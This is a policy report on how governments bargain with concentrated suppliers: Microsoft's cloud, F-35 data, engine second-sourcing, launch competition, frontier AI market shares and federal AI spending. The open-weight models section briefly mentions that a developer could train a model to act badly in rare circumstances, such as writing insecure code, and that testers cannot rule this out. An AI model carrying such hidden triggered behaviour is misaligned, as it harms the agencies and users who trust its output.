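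FedRAMP ended its review of Microsoft's GCC High in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, and told the company to start again. By then the Justice Department had been using the product for more than three years, because the rules allowed agencies to adopt products still under review. The department's chief information officer took Microsoft's side at a meeting in December. She had approved the product herself, and leaving it would have been expensive and difficult.

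A new FedRAMP team tried again in 2024 but managed to examine only two of GCC High's many services. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It still authorized the product in December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product. Microsoft says it has met the conditions.

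FedRAMP could formally have refused authorization at any point in the review, but each new customer made refusal harder. Microsoft had little reason to hurry while it could keep selling.

### Engineers in China

The Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive cloud data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft relied on a global workforce. A former Microsoft manager told ProPublica that, about a decade ago, department officials raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. He said that hiring them broadly would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government.

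Microsoft instead used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands from foreign engineers, some of them in China, into the government's systems. A contractor advertised one such job in 2025 at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with technical skills preferred but not required. One escort said of the engineers' work, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system said the damage the engineers could do was limited, and another former employee pointed to safeguards such as audit logs.

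Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but senior defense officials said they had not known. A security plan the company gave the Defense Department in 2025, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China.

ProPublica published its investigation on July 15, 2025. Three days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a review, and within hours Microsoft said it had stopped using China-based engineers for the department's cloud systems, ProPublica reported. The arrangement had lasted nearly a decade. The delay in ending it came from a lack of information, since the department got the change almost as soon as it knew what to ask for.

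Microsoft quickly stopped using engineers in China on the department's systems, but engineers in India, the European Union and elsewhere continued to work on them. Meeting this narrower demand was much cheaper than switching entirely to American staff would have been, so Microsoft's speed does not prove that it could always have used only American staff.

The penalties were mild. In August, the department sent Microsoft a "letter of concern", which is less serious than the "cure notice" that can lead to contract termination, according to ProPublica. It also ordered an outside audit and began an investigation. GSA announced its new Microsoft agreement days later.

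The department did tighten its rules. ProPublica reported that from September 2025 cloud companies could no longer use staff from adversarial countries, escorts had to understand the technology they supervised, and companies had to log each command and the engineer's country of origin. In December, Congress wrote the ban into law for people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and required regular briefings on whether the controls worked. The Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's questions about the progress of the audit and investigation. The new logs should make future violations easier to detect if government staff read them.

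### Technical data for the F-35

Lockheed Martin is the only company that can supply the F-35, and the military has no close substitute. The government wanted to do more of the maintenance itself, which requires technical data such as detailed repair instructions. But the program had originally planned to rely heavily on contractors and did not secure all the data the government would need to take over more of the work.

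GAO reported in September 2023 that only about 55 percent of the fleet could perform at least one of its missions in March of that year, far below the program's goals. The causes included a backlog of more than 10,000 components waiting for repair, partly because the military was late in setting up its own repair facilities. Maintenance crews at air bases also lacked technical data and training. GAO found that the Defense Department had not decided how much of the work it wanted to take over from contractors, or identified and obtained the data it would need.

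The government knew a lot about the F-35's problems but had little leverage to fix them. To buy the data after the aircraft are in service, the government has to negotiate with the one company that owns the data and profits from the maintenance work.

Congress has not solved the problem. The December 2025 defense act that banned China-based cloud support did not include significant "right to repair" provisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Such provisions would help the military maintain equipment without the manufacturer. A likely reason for the difference is that the ban cost suppliers little, while a right to repair would threaten a large source of their income.

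The government also had difficulty using its power to refuse deliveries, because doing so left the military without aircraft it needed. In July 2023, it stopped accepting new F-35s because an upgrade to their hardware and software was not ready. A year later, it resumed deliveries with interim software and held back part of the payment. GAO reported in September 2025 that all 110 aircraft delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, and that the contract still let the company earn some of its incentive fee for deliveries up to 60 days late.

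### Why the results differed

| Demand | Alternatives to the supplier | How the state could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified submarines | One other shipyard | Navy staff at the yard, signed records and audits | No certified submarine lost in the first 50 years |
| Free security logs | Other clouds, but switching was expensive | Agencies could see the logs | Microsoft agreed soon after the intrusion |
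| Encryption details for GCC High | Other clouds, but switching was expensive | Microsoft's documents and meetings with its staff | FedRAMP authorized the product without the details it wanted |
| No China-based support staff | Other clouds, but switching was expensive | A security plan written by Microsoft | Unmet for nearly a decade, then met within days of disclosure |
| F-35 technical data | None for this aircraft | Program staff and GAO audits | Still incomplete when GAO reported in 2023 |

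The number of suppliers does not explain these results. The Navy had fewer alternatives than the agencies that used Microsoft's cloud, yet it had far more control. Microsoft's response also varied between demands, although the number of competing clouds changed little. It agreed to changes involving logs and staff in China, which were cheap to make, but for years resisted providing encryption details that its own engineers may have had trouble producing.

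Expertise and inspection rights explain more of the pattern. The Navy has engineers who write the standards and staff at the yard who see the work, whereas the Defense Department relied on Microsoft's own description of who was maintaining its cloud. But knowing about a problem was not enough in the GCC High case, where FedRAMP's reviewers recognized it but could not act on it, or in the F-35 program, where auditors described the missing data in detail.

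The power to stop work seems to matter most when the state can use it early. SUBSAFE certification comes before a submarine begins normal service, so a refusal delays one vessel. Several agencies already depended on GCC High while FedRAMP was still deciding whether to authorize it, so a refusal would have disrupted all of them. In 1963 the Navy could also restrict submarines to shallow water, where they could still do some of their work, but an agency has no comparable way to restrict its email.

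The shipyards may instead accept SUBSAFE because the Navy is their only customer for nuclear submarines, while Microsoft has more than a billion customers. The F-35 case weakens this explanation, because Lockheed Martin also depends heavily on the US government and still kept valuable data. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because the Navy pays for the extra work that SUBSAFE requires, whereas handing over the F-35 data would take future business away from Lockheed. Buyer power may be enough to make a supplier do extra paid work but not to make it give up future business.

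Five demands on a handful of suppliers are too few to separate these explanations, and the sample is unrepresentative. Microsoft's failures became well known because hackers and journalists exposed them. The Navy presents SUBSAFE as a model for others, and much of the public evidence about it comes from the Navy's own admirals. The sample leaves out suppliers that met a demand without publicity and agencies that never dared to make one.

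Submarines also have the advantage of settled physical standards. Engineers know what pressure a joint must withstand and can test it, but methods for checking AI models are much less mature. The Navy revised its submarine safety criterion 37 times in the program's first 11 years before setting it out in a manual in 1974. A model developer may release several generations of its product over 11 years. A government could copy the Navy's rule that certification comes before use more easily than the standards themselves.

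## Attempts to keep a second supplier

Some governments have tried to end their dependence on one company through second sourcing, which means paying to keep a second supplier able to deliver the same thing. The US Air Force did this with fighter engines in the 1980s, after failing for years to get a better engine from its only supplier.

### The fighter engine competition

Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine, which powered the F-15 and F-16 fighters, entered service in 1974. It was very powerful for its weight but had two serious faults. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, Camm's report for the research organization RAND, describes both. Under some conditions the engine stalled and the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight, which was especially dangerous in the single-engine F-16. The F100 also wore out quickly and needed a lot of maintenance. The Air Force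 and Pratt could not agree on who should pay to fix these problems, and the original contract had set no requirements for durability or reliability.

General Electric (GE) had lost the competitions to power the F-14, F-15 and F-16. In 1975, it used its own money to build a demonstration engine, drawing on its work for the B-1 bomber. Congress authorized $15 million the next year, and in 1979 the Air Force paid for limited development. Few of the officials involved expected to buy many GE engines, and many saw the competition mainly as a way to frighten Pratt into responding.

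The Air Force asked Pratt and GE to quote prices for different shares of the order. Pratt tried to discourage a split. If it received even one engine fewer than the full order, its warranty would cost about three times what the Air Force expected to need for repairs. GE's warranty became cheaper as GE's share fell.

In February 1984, the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt. According to GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984), this split cost more than giving the whole order to either company. The Air Force accepted the extra cost because it expected savings in later competitions and more responsive contractors. It also wanted protection against a stoppage at one firm and more production capacity in case of war.

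The Air Force set new shares each year:

| Fiscal year | GE | Pratt & Whitney |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 75% | 25% |
| 1986 | 54% | 46% |
| 1988 | 45% | 55% |
| 1990 | 36% | 64% |

The 1985 figures leave out 120 engines that the Air Force had already bought from Pratt without competition to keep aircraft production on schedule. With those included, Pratt still got more of that year's business. It took the lead in the competed orders in fiscal 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders*, and kept it for at least three years.

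The Air Force could use these shares to reward or punish the two companies. In late 1984, its auditors found problems with purchasing and quality control at GE's main engine plant. Pratt had improved its offer, and in January 1985 the Air Force cut GE's share from 75 to 54 percent. Camm argues that the threat of moving orders made both companies more responsive and made it cheaper to monitor whether they kept their promises. Agencies using Microsoft's GCC High could not make a comparable threat, because they could not move a quarter of their email to a rival each year.

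### Better engines and disputed savings

Reliability was the main goal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009), and the Air Force achieved it. Pilots could move the throttle freely without risking a stall. A 1990 chart in the same magazine shows the minimum interval between overhauls of an engine's hottest parts rising from 1,800 to 4,000 operating cycles.

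Competition was only one of the causes. Both companies modified existing engines, which involved little technical risk, and the Air Force's propulsion office had experienced managers and better methods of testing durability. The engineers told Camm that the warranties had not changed their designs, but bidding on a warranty forced each company to reveal how well it expected its engine to perform. A buyer of AI could use warranties in the same way, since a developer that must quote a price for covering failures has to estimate how often they will happen.

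The savings are harder to establish because nobody knows what Pratt would have charged without a rival. In *Defense Acquisitions*, Sullivan (2007), a GAO director, reports Air Force figures showing savings over the first four years of nearly 30 percent on purchase costs, about 16 percent on operation and support, and 21 percent overall. These figures compare actual costs with the program's original estimate, which may have been too high.

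In *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*, Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues (2012) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, used a better comparison. They estimated how a single supplier's price would have fallen as the supplier gained experience. Compared with that estimate, competition saved 11 to 18 percent of purchase costs. Their range also covers a Navy engine that GE designed and Pratt built as a second source.

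The size of the savings mattered when Congress pushed for a second F-35 engine, which GE and Rolls-Royce would develop as an alternative to Pratt's. Sullivan estimated that competition would pay for itself if it saved 10.3 to 12.3 percent. Woolsey and colleagues estimated that it would have to save 40 percent if the companies competed only on the purchase of engines, and 18 percent if they also competed on support.

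Sullivan's estimate also assumed savings on both purchase and support, so the 18 percent figure is the fairer comparison. Most of the remaining gap comes from the cost of maintaining two designs for decades. Woolsey and colleagues estimated this cost at $4.6 billion, including spare parts, engineering staff and software, while GAO assumed no extra support costs. The Pentagon had rarely combined purchase and support in one competition, so no record showed whether 18 percent was achievable.

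The Pentagon ended the second engine program in 2011. *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was* (2025) recounts how a later effort to develop a new type of fighter engine with both companies also ended before production. Political support for second sourcing has been hard to sustain because the government pays most of the cost years before it sees the benefits.

### When a second source does not pay

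Manufacturers usually get cheaper with practice, so dividing an order leaves both suppliers with higher costs. Suppose the cost per unit falls by 10 percent each time a company's total output doubles, and one supplier could make the whole order for 1,000. If two suppliers each make half, both miss the last doubling, and production costs 1,000 ÷ 0.9 = 1,111. If preparing the second supplier costs another 50, competition has to reduce prices by a fraction *s* such that

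1,111 × (1 − *s*) + 50 = 1,000

This gives *s* = 14.5 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but the result is in the middle of the range of savings that Woolsey and colleagues found for engines, which helps explain why careful analysts disagreed about the F-35.

The government also knows less about costs than its supplier does. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second sourcing and the experience curve*, model a developer that makes the first batch of a weapon and then bids against a second source for the rest. Under the cheapest contracts that get the developer to reveal its true costs, the government stops buying the weapon if the developer reports high costs and switches to an even more expensive alternative. The alternative is valuable even if the government rarely uses it, because it discourages the developer from exaggerating its costs.

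Riordan and Sappington (1989) are more pessimistic in *Second Sourcing*. In their model, a second source often has limited value and in many cases leaves society worse off than a single supplier would. One danger is that a developer who expects to share production has less to gain from investing in a good design.

Splitting orders can also weaken competition, since two companies that expect to share the work have an incentive to keep their prices high. Keeping prices high is easier when each company knows the other's costs. Lyon (2000), in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, tested this idea on 14 missile systems. A second source lowered the average unit cost by the seventh year for missiles with complex guidance, where rivals' costs are harder to guess, but Lyon found no savings for simple missiles.

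Other missile studies disagree about the average effect. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) found that all four programs it examined lost money. But the Pentagon has tended to add a second source after quality problems, so a simple comparison can be misleading. *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (Lyon, 2006) corrected for this and found that a second source did reduce costs.

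Several of these costs should be lower for AI. Rival frontier models already exist, and commercial customers and investors have paid for most of their development, so a government does not have to finance a second design. Dividing orders between suppliers also sacrifices little manufacturing experience. The extra costs fall mainly on the agency, which must test a second model, get it authorized and connect it to the agency's systems.

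### A new competitor in space launch

The government can also gain a supplier by opening a market it had closed. In 2006, Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their government rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). Commercial demand had been too weak to support both. The FTC accepted that the venture would reduce competition but allowed it, with conditions, because the Defense Department said the venture would make access to space more reliable. ULA then had a near-monopoly on launching large military satellites.

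SpaceX became a credible rival with money from a different public customer, NASA, which helped pay to develop its Falcon 9 rocket and in 2008 gave the company a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. In late 2013, the Air Force nevertheless committed to buying about three dozen rocket cores from ULA without competition. SpaceX sued in April 2014, arguing that it should have been able to bid for some of the launches. It dropped the case in January 2015 after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition. The Air Force certified Falcon 9 that May.

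In 2016, SpaceX won its first competitive military contract, to launch a GPS satellite, for $82.7 million. An Air Force general said this was about 40 percent below earlier estimates. ULA had not bid, but SpaceX did not know it would be the only bidder. The saving is hard to measure exactly, because the government had been paying ULA separately to keep its launch sites and staff ready.

The market has since become less concentrated, and SpaceX now leads it. In April 2025, the Space Force, which had taken over these launches from the Air Force, divided an expected 54 missions among SpaceX (28), ULA (19) and Blue Origin (7). These shares give an HHI of about 4,100, which still counts as highly concentrated. SpaceX had also picked up GPS launches meant for ULA's delayed Vulcan rocket.

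In June 2025, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said during a public quarrel with President Trump that the company would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours. NASA had hired both Boeing and SpaceX for this job in 2014 and given Boeing the larger contract, but problems with Boeing's Starliner capsule had left SpaceX as NASA's only working American option. Paying two suppliers therefore did not guarantee that both would be available.

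### Open calls for new ideas

An agency can exclude newcomers by describing too precisely what it wants. The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, which funds research at small companies, traditionally asked for specific technologies. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, published by Microeconomic Insights, quotes one Air Force topic, "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials." According to the Cato Institute, critics complained that experienced applicants repeatedly won awards but produced little that the military used. In 2018, the Air Force also began running open calls, in which a company could propose any technology that might be useful.

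*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. To estimate the effect of an award, it compares companies whose proposals ranked just above the cutoff with those just below it in the same competition. These companies should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. Comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the effect, because better companies are more likely to win and would probably have done better anyway.

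Winning an open award made a company more likely to obtain defense contracts outside the SBIR program, a sign that the military adopted its technology. It also increased venture capital investment and patenting. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on these outcomes but made further SBIR awards more likely.

Open calls attracted more new entrants, so the difference might have come from the companies rather than the freedom to propose ideas. Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness matters on its own. In an earlier version of the study (2021), they found that winning also increased innovation in the less specific conventional topics.

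These awards are far too small to pay for training a frontier model and are more relevant to companies that build applications on top of models. They also suggest that an agency should describe the task it needs done instead of naming a product. That would have helped NAVSEA, whose requirements became tied to Microsoft's own tools.

Wider competition can still harm performance. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* examines a rule that required defense agencies to publicize certain contracts. Publicity brought in more bidders and lowered prices but also led to more cost overruns and delays. An agency that attracts unfamiliar AI suppliers will need to test their products more carefully.

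### From one cloud supplier to four

The Pentagon originally wanted a single company to build its main cloud. The contract, called Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Officials argued that managing several suppliers would be more complex and would slow the project down.

Microsoft won the contract in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump had improperly influenced the decision, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021, saying that its needs had changed. It had chosen a single supplier to save time but lost nearly two years, partly because a competitor that loses a winner-take-all contract of this size has a strong reason to sue.

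In December 2022, the Pentagon awarded JEDI's successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They share a ceiling of $9 billion and compete for individual orders. The award did not set each company's share, so the number of suppliers is a poor measure of concentration. If one company received 70 percent of the spending and the others 10 percent each, the HHI would be 5,200.

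The new contract makes it easier to choose a different cloud for a new system, but it does not make existing systems portable, as NAVSEA found in 2025.

### Proposals for AI purchases

Several proposals aim to make it easier to switch suppliers. Eyre recommends that agencies ban egress fees, use more than one cloud provider and require suppliers to hand over the data their systems produce. Cloud companies would also have to treat customers neutrally, for example by charging an agency that is developing a model no more for computing than they charge their own AI developers. Eyre expects suppliers to accept this rule because they would deny discriminating in the first place. Agencies would still find it hard to check a company's internal prices, although they can easily see an egress fee on their bills.

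Agencies can write most of these terms into their own solicitations without new legislation, but the terms bind only the winner of each contract. A presidential order could cover many contracts at once, although courts disagree about how far a president can use procurement law to impose conditions on contractors.

A model-neutral platform lets an agency send the same request to models from different companies. GSA's USAi offers this choice, and the Pentagon moved to several AI models after its dispute with Anthropic. An agency can still become locked in to the platform, as Palantir's ownership of the Maven Smart System illustrates. Models also respond differently to the same instructions, so an agency needs its own tests to check whether a replacement works.

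Having several models may improve a buyer's bargaining position more than its protection against failure. Sullivan argued that two separately designed F-35 engines were unlikely to develop the same serious fault at once. AI models may be less independent. Corrigan warns of a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers build nearly identical systems with similar vulnerabilities. An agency that wants a reliable backup should therefore test whether it fails on the same inputs as the main model.

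In December 2024, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act. The bill would have required the Pentagon to use competitive procedures when buying cloud services and AI models, and to protect government data from unauthorized use by suppliers. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The government could also run a model itself. In the bargaining example, an agency with no alternative to supplier A pays 60. If the agency could run an open-weight model worth 80 at a cost of 20, its outside option would be worth 60, and A's price would fall to 20 + ½ × (100 − 20 − 60) = 30. The agency would pay half as much without using the weaker model, if A believed the agency could run it.

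This threat requires staff who can run and evaluate a model. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, especially in the data systems that feed military AI, while still buying some commercial technology. They accept that this means higher initial costs and some inefficiency. Fort Eustis, the army base that lost its own service staff, shows the risk of waiting too long to rebuild.

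### The cost of duplication

Opponents of the second F-35 engine argued that it would mean two supply chains and twice as many technical problems, and that failures that ground a whole fleet are extremely rare. An agency that uses two AI models likewise has to repeat its security reviews, tests and staff training. To keep a system portable, the agency may also have to avoid a supplier's most convenient tools, which can delay the benefits of adoption.

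The bargaining example gives a rough idea of how much delay is worth accepting to get a portable system. A switching cost of 30 raised the renewal price from 25 to 40, so a portable system would save the agency 15 at each renewal. Delaying the first contract by a fifth of its length would lose the agency a fifth of its net benefit of 75, which is also 15. Several renewals would justify a longer delay, but a very low introductory price would justify less, because the discount already gives the agency part of the supplier's later profit.

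Portability can be worthwhile even when it does not save money, because it helps an agency leave a supplier that refuses a safety term.

An agency may not need to divide its purchases to get these benefits. The Air Force had to keep ordering engines from both companies because only militaries buy large fighter engines. Frontier developers have customers outside government, so an agency can buy mainly from one and keep a second model authorized, connected and regularly tested. The cost is then mostly staff time, but the backup is useful only if the agency sometimes runs real work on it.

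## How concentrated frontier AI is, and how much government buying counts

An agency can keep a second model ready only if another developer makes a good one. By late 2026, at least three companies made good models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their market shares vary widely depending on whether one counts revenue, usage or business customers.

### Market shares by different measures

Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue. In late November 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $81 billion, according to *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two companies (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

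Part of that gap comes from accounting. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion.

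Annualized figures can also exceed actual revenue. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, which is a rate of $40 billion a year.

Google's AI revenue is hard to separate because it sells Gemini alongside its cloud, office and search products. Without that figure, revenue data can only give a range for the HHI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts revenue in the summer of 2026 at $65 billion for Anthropic and just over $40 billion for OpenAI, and cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. On those figures, the two companies would have shares of about 32.5 and 20 percent, which contribute about 1,456 points to the HHI. If many small firms shared the rest of the market, the HHI would stay close to that figure, but if Google had all of it, the HHI would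 be above 3,700. If the market were defined as only these three developers, the HHI would be at least 3,333, the value for three equal firms.

Company surveys allow a firmer calculation, but they are about a year old. Aigazine reported 2025 figures from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. They put Anthropic at about 40 percent of enterprise usage, OpenAI at 27 percent, Google at 21 percent and Meta at 8 percent. The index is 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834, and the remaining 4 percent can add at most 16 points.

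Another venture capital firm, a16z, got a very different ranking at around the same time, with OpenAI receiving about 56 percent of spending. It surveyed 100 chief information officers at some of the world's largest companies, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Menlo surveyed about 500 US executives. The two firms also measured different things, which can affect the ranking because a company can use a cheap model heavily while spending most of its money on an expensive one.

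Data on business customers are more recent. The payments company Ramp counts a business as an AI customer if it pays for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of the businesses in Ramp's sample did so in September. In May, Anthropic was slightly ahead of OpenAI, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). These percentages can't be used to calculate an HHI, because one business can pay both companies and a small subscription counts as much as a large contract.

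| Measure | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | November 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion, or about $70 billion by Anthropic's method | Unknown | Unknown |
| Business customers in Ramp's data | May 2026 | 41% | 39% | Not given | Not applicable |
| Usage in Menlo's survey | 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | About 2,850 |
| Spending expected by a16z's respondents | 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% | About 3,500 |

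The surveys disagree about who leads but agree that the market is highly concentrated, since both results are far above the 1,800 threshold.

### Why there are so few frontier developers

A developer has to pay for training a model before it can sell anything, and the cost is the same however many customers it finds. If a model costs $5 billion to develop and every dollar of sales costs 50 cents in computing, the developer needs $10 billion in sales to break even. A rival with an equally good model and the same costs but only $2 billion in sales would lose $4 billion.

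Computing capacity is an even larger commitment. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic disclosed $637 billion of computing commitments in the prospectus for its stock market listing. These run for years and include minimum payments even if the company doesn't use the capacity. By late November, the total had reached about $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI, according to Parekh. A newcomer would have to convince investors and data center owners that it could make payments on this scale.

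A feedback loop that You and Bye describe also favors whichever company is already ahead. Better models bring in revenue, which buys the computing capacity to produce better models. Anthropic still overtook a larger rival.

Frontier AI developers get much of their money and computing capacity through partnerships with cloud companies. In April 2026, Amazon committed up to $25 billion of new investment in Anthropic, which promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Fried notes that these companies are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors. The HHI does not reflect these ties because it treats developers as independent. For example, an agency that replaces Claude with Gemini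 is switching to Google, which owns a stake in Anthropic.

Experienced researchers are scarce too, and the leading companies can pay the most for them. Anthropic's revenue is $6.6 million per employee, slightly less than Nvidia's. Talent may become a smaller obstacle as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic's prospectus describes models that write much of the company's code and increasingly do its research (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A newcomer might then need fewer people but even more computing capacity.

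None of these causes depends on government contracts, so frontier AI would probably have only a few developers even if no public body bought it. The shortage of missile makers, by contrast, has a lot to do with how the Pentagon buys missiles.

### Forces that widen the choice

The leading developer has changed quickly. According to Menlo Ventures (2025), OpenAI had half of the enterprise market by usage at the end of 2023, but by mid-2025 it had 25 percent and Anthropic had 32 percent. OpenAI's share alone added 2,500 points to the HHI in 2023, more than the entire index in mid-2025, which was between about 2,130 and 2,300. Concentration then rose again as Anthropic grew. The HHI can therefore be high even when developers compete strongly for first place.

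Business customers also switch readily. Begeek reports that companies in Ramp's data change models according to performance, price and data restrictions. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage, without multi-year commitments. By contrast, British cloud customers hardly ever switch providers.

Buyers also still have good alternatives. In November 2026, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same list price and the same score, about 174, on a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. In the worked bargaining example, the supplier's profit depended on how much better its model was than the second-best one. With two models this close, a buyer that is not locked in should get a good price.

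Falling costs help buyers that don't need the newest model. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. An agency that wants to summarize letters can choose among many cheap models, while one that wants to find flaws in military software may have only two or three candidates.

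### Open-weight models as an alternative

An agency can run an open-weight model on its own servers or on any suitable cloud. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

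Benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on new tasks. Even ten months is a short delay for an agency that takes two years to award a contract.

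Parts of the US government cannot use the best open-weight models because they are Chinese. The defense act of December 2025 requires the Defense Department to keep its systems free of AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and certain other companies linked to China. One concern is that these companies might pass users' data to the Chinese government. An agency can largely remove this risk by running the model on its own servers. But the developer could also have trained the model to behave badly in rare circumstances, for example by writing insecure code, and testers have no reliable way to rule this out. For an agency under such a ban, the relevant gap is six months rather than three.

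Few companies used open-weight models heavily in mid-2025, when Meta's Llama had 9 percent of enterprise usage and DeepSeek had 1 percent, according to Menlo Ventures. But even an unused model can improve an agency's bargaining position, as in the worked example.

The effect on safety is mixed. A developer cannot withdraw a model that an agency has already downloaded, and would struggle to enforce usage restrictions. But the agency loses a supplier that could watch for misuse or fix newly discovered flaws, so it has to do more of the safety work itself.

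### What the federal government spends on AI

The most detailed public count of federal AI contracts is Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*. Dawson, Denford and Desouza wrote it and also summarize it in a separate article, *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. The count uses federal contract data compiled by the company Leadership Connect. The first paper in the Brookings series selected contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions.

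| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 961 | 1,743 |
| Agencies with AI contracts | 23 | 28 |
| Money obligated | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |

A follow-up article, Denford, Dawson and Desouza's *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026), puts 2024 obligations at $355 million. That appears to be a mistake, because the article also reports a 966 percent increase, which fits only the $675 million figure.

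An obligation is a legal commitment to pay, though the payment may come later. The potential value, or ceiling, is the most the government could spend if it used every option and placed every order the contracts allow. In 2026, agencies had obligated only about 8 percent of the ceilings. Many contracts commit the government to pay only when it places an order, so some of the remaining money may never reach a supplier. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with AI companies also set ceilings, of $200 million each, and actual sales may be lower.

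The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of the potential value. According to Denford and colleagues, AI contracts came to only $197 million at the Commerce Department, $138 million at Health and Human Services, and $45 million at NASA. A civilian agency that negotiates alone therefore has very little bargaining power.

The leading suppliers by contract value were Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC. None of them is a frontier developer. They mostly build systems, analyze data or provide advice, and may pay a developer or a cloud company for the underlying model. The data do not show how much they pass on. Of all suppliers, 87 percent had only one or two contracts. Dawson and colleagues take this as a sign that the market is open to newcomers, although these suppliers could also be firms that never win a larger contract.

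A search for words in contract descriptions misses AI included in other software, such as the chatbot in GSA's maintenance system. It can also count the full value of a contract in which AI plays a minor part. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), from the market research service GovWin, reports $5.6 billion of obligations over three years, an average of almost $1.9 billion a year, and growth of only 6 percent over the period. Some of the tenfold increase in the Brookings data may therefore come from agencies labeling more of their contracts as AI.

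### The government's share of developers' revenue

If all $7.2 billion of federal obligations went to Anthropic and OpenAI in a single year, it would equal about 5 percent of their combined annualized revenue. The true share must be much smaller because other companies hold the largest contracts. If the government spent the full $91.8 billion over five years, that would be about $18 billion a year, or 12 to 14 percent of the two companies' current annualized revenue, but much of it would go to other companies like Palantir.

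Better evidence comes from statements Anthropic's executives made in court in March 2026, after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, including over $150 million tied to the Defense Department, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The company's total annualized revenue had just passed $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). The public sector therefore accounted for roughly 3 percent of revenue, and the Defense Department for less than 1 percent. These figures are unlikely to be too low, because Anthropic had a reason to emphasize its losses in the lawsuit.

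Private customers matter far more than government ones. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about 5 percent each. Any one of them probably brought in more revenue than the whole public sector.

No similar breakdown is available for OpenAI or Google. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a huge advertising business, so it depends even less than Anthropic on AI sales to the government.

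Unlike AI companies, missile makers often have the government as their only buyer. At the time of the defense mergers, it provided about 70 percent of Lockheed Martin's revenue. The government therefore mostly lacks in AI the buyer power that may have kept weapons prices down.

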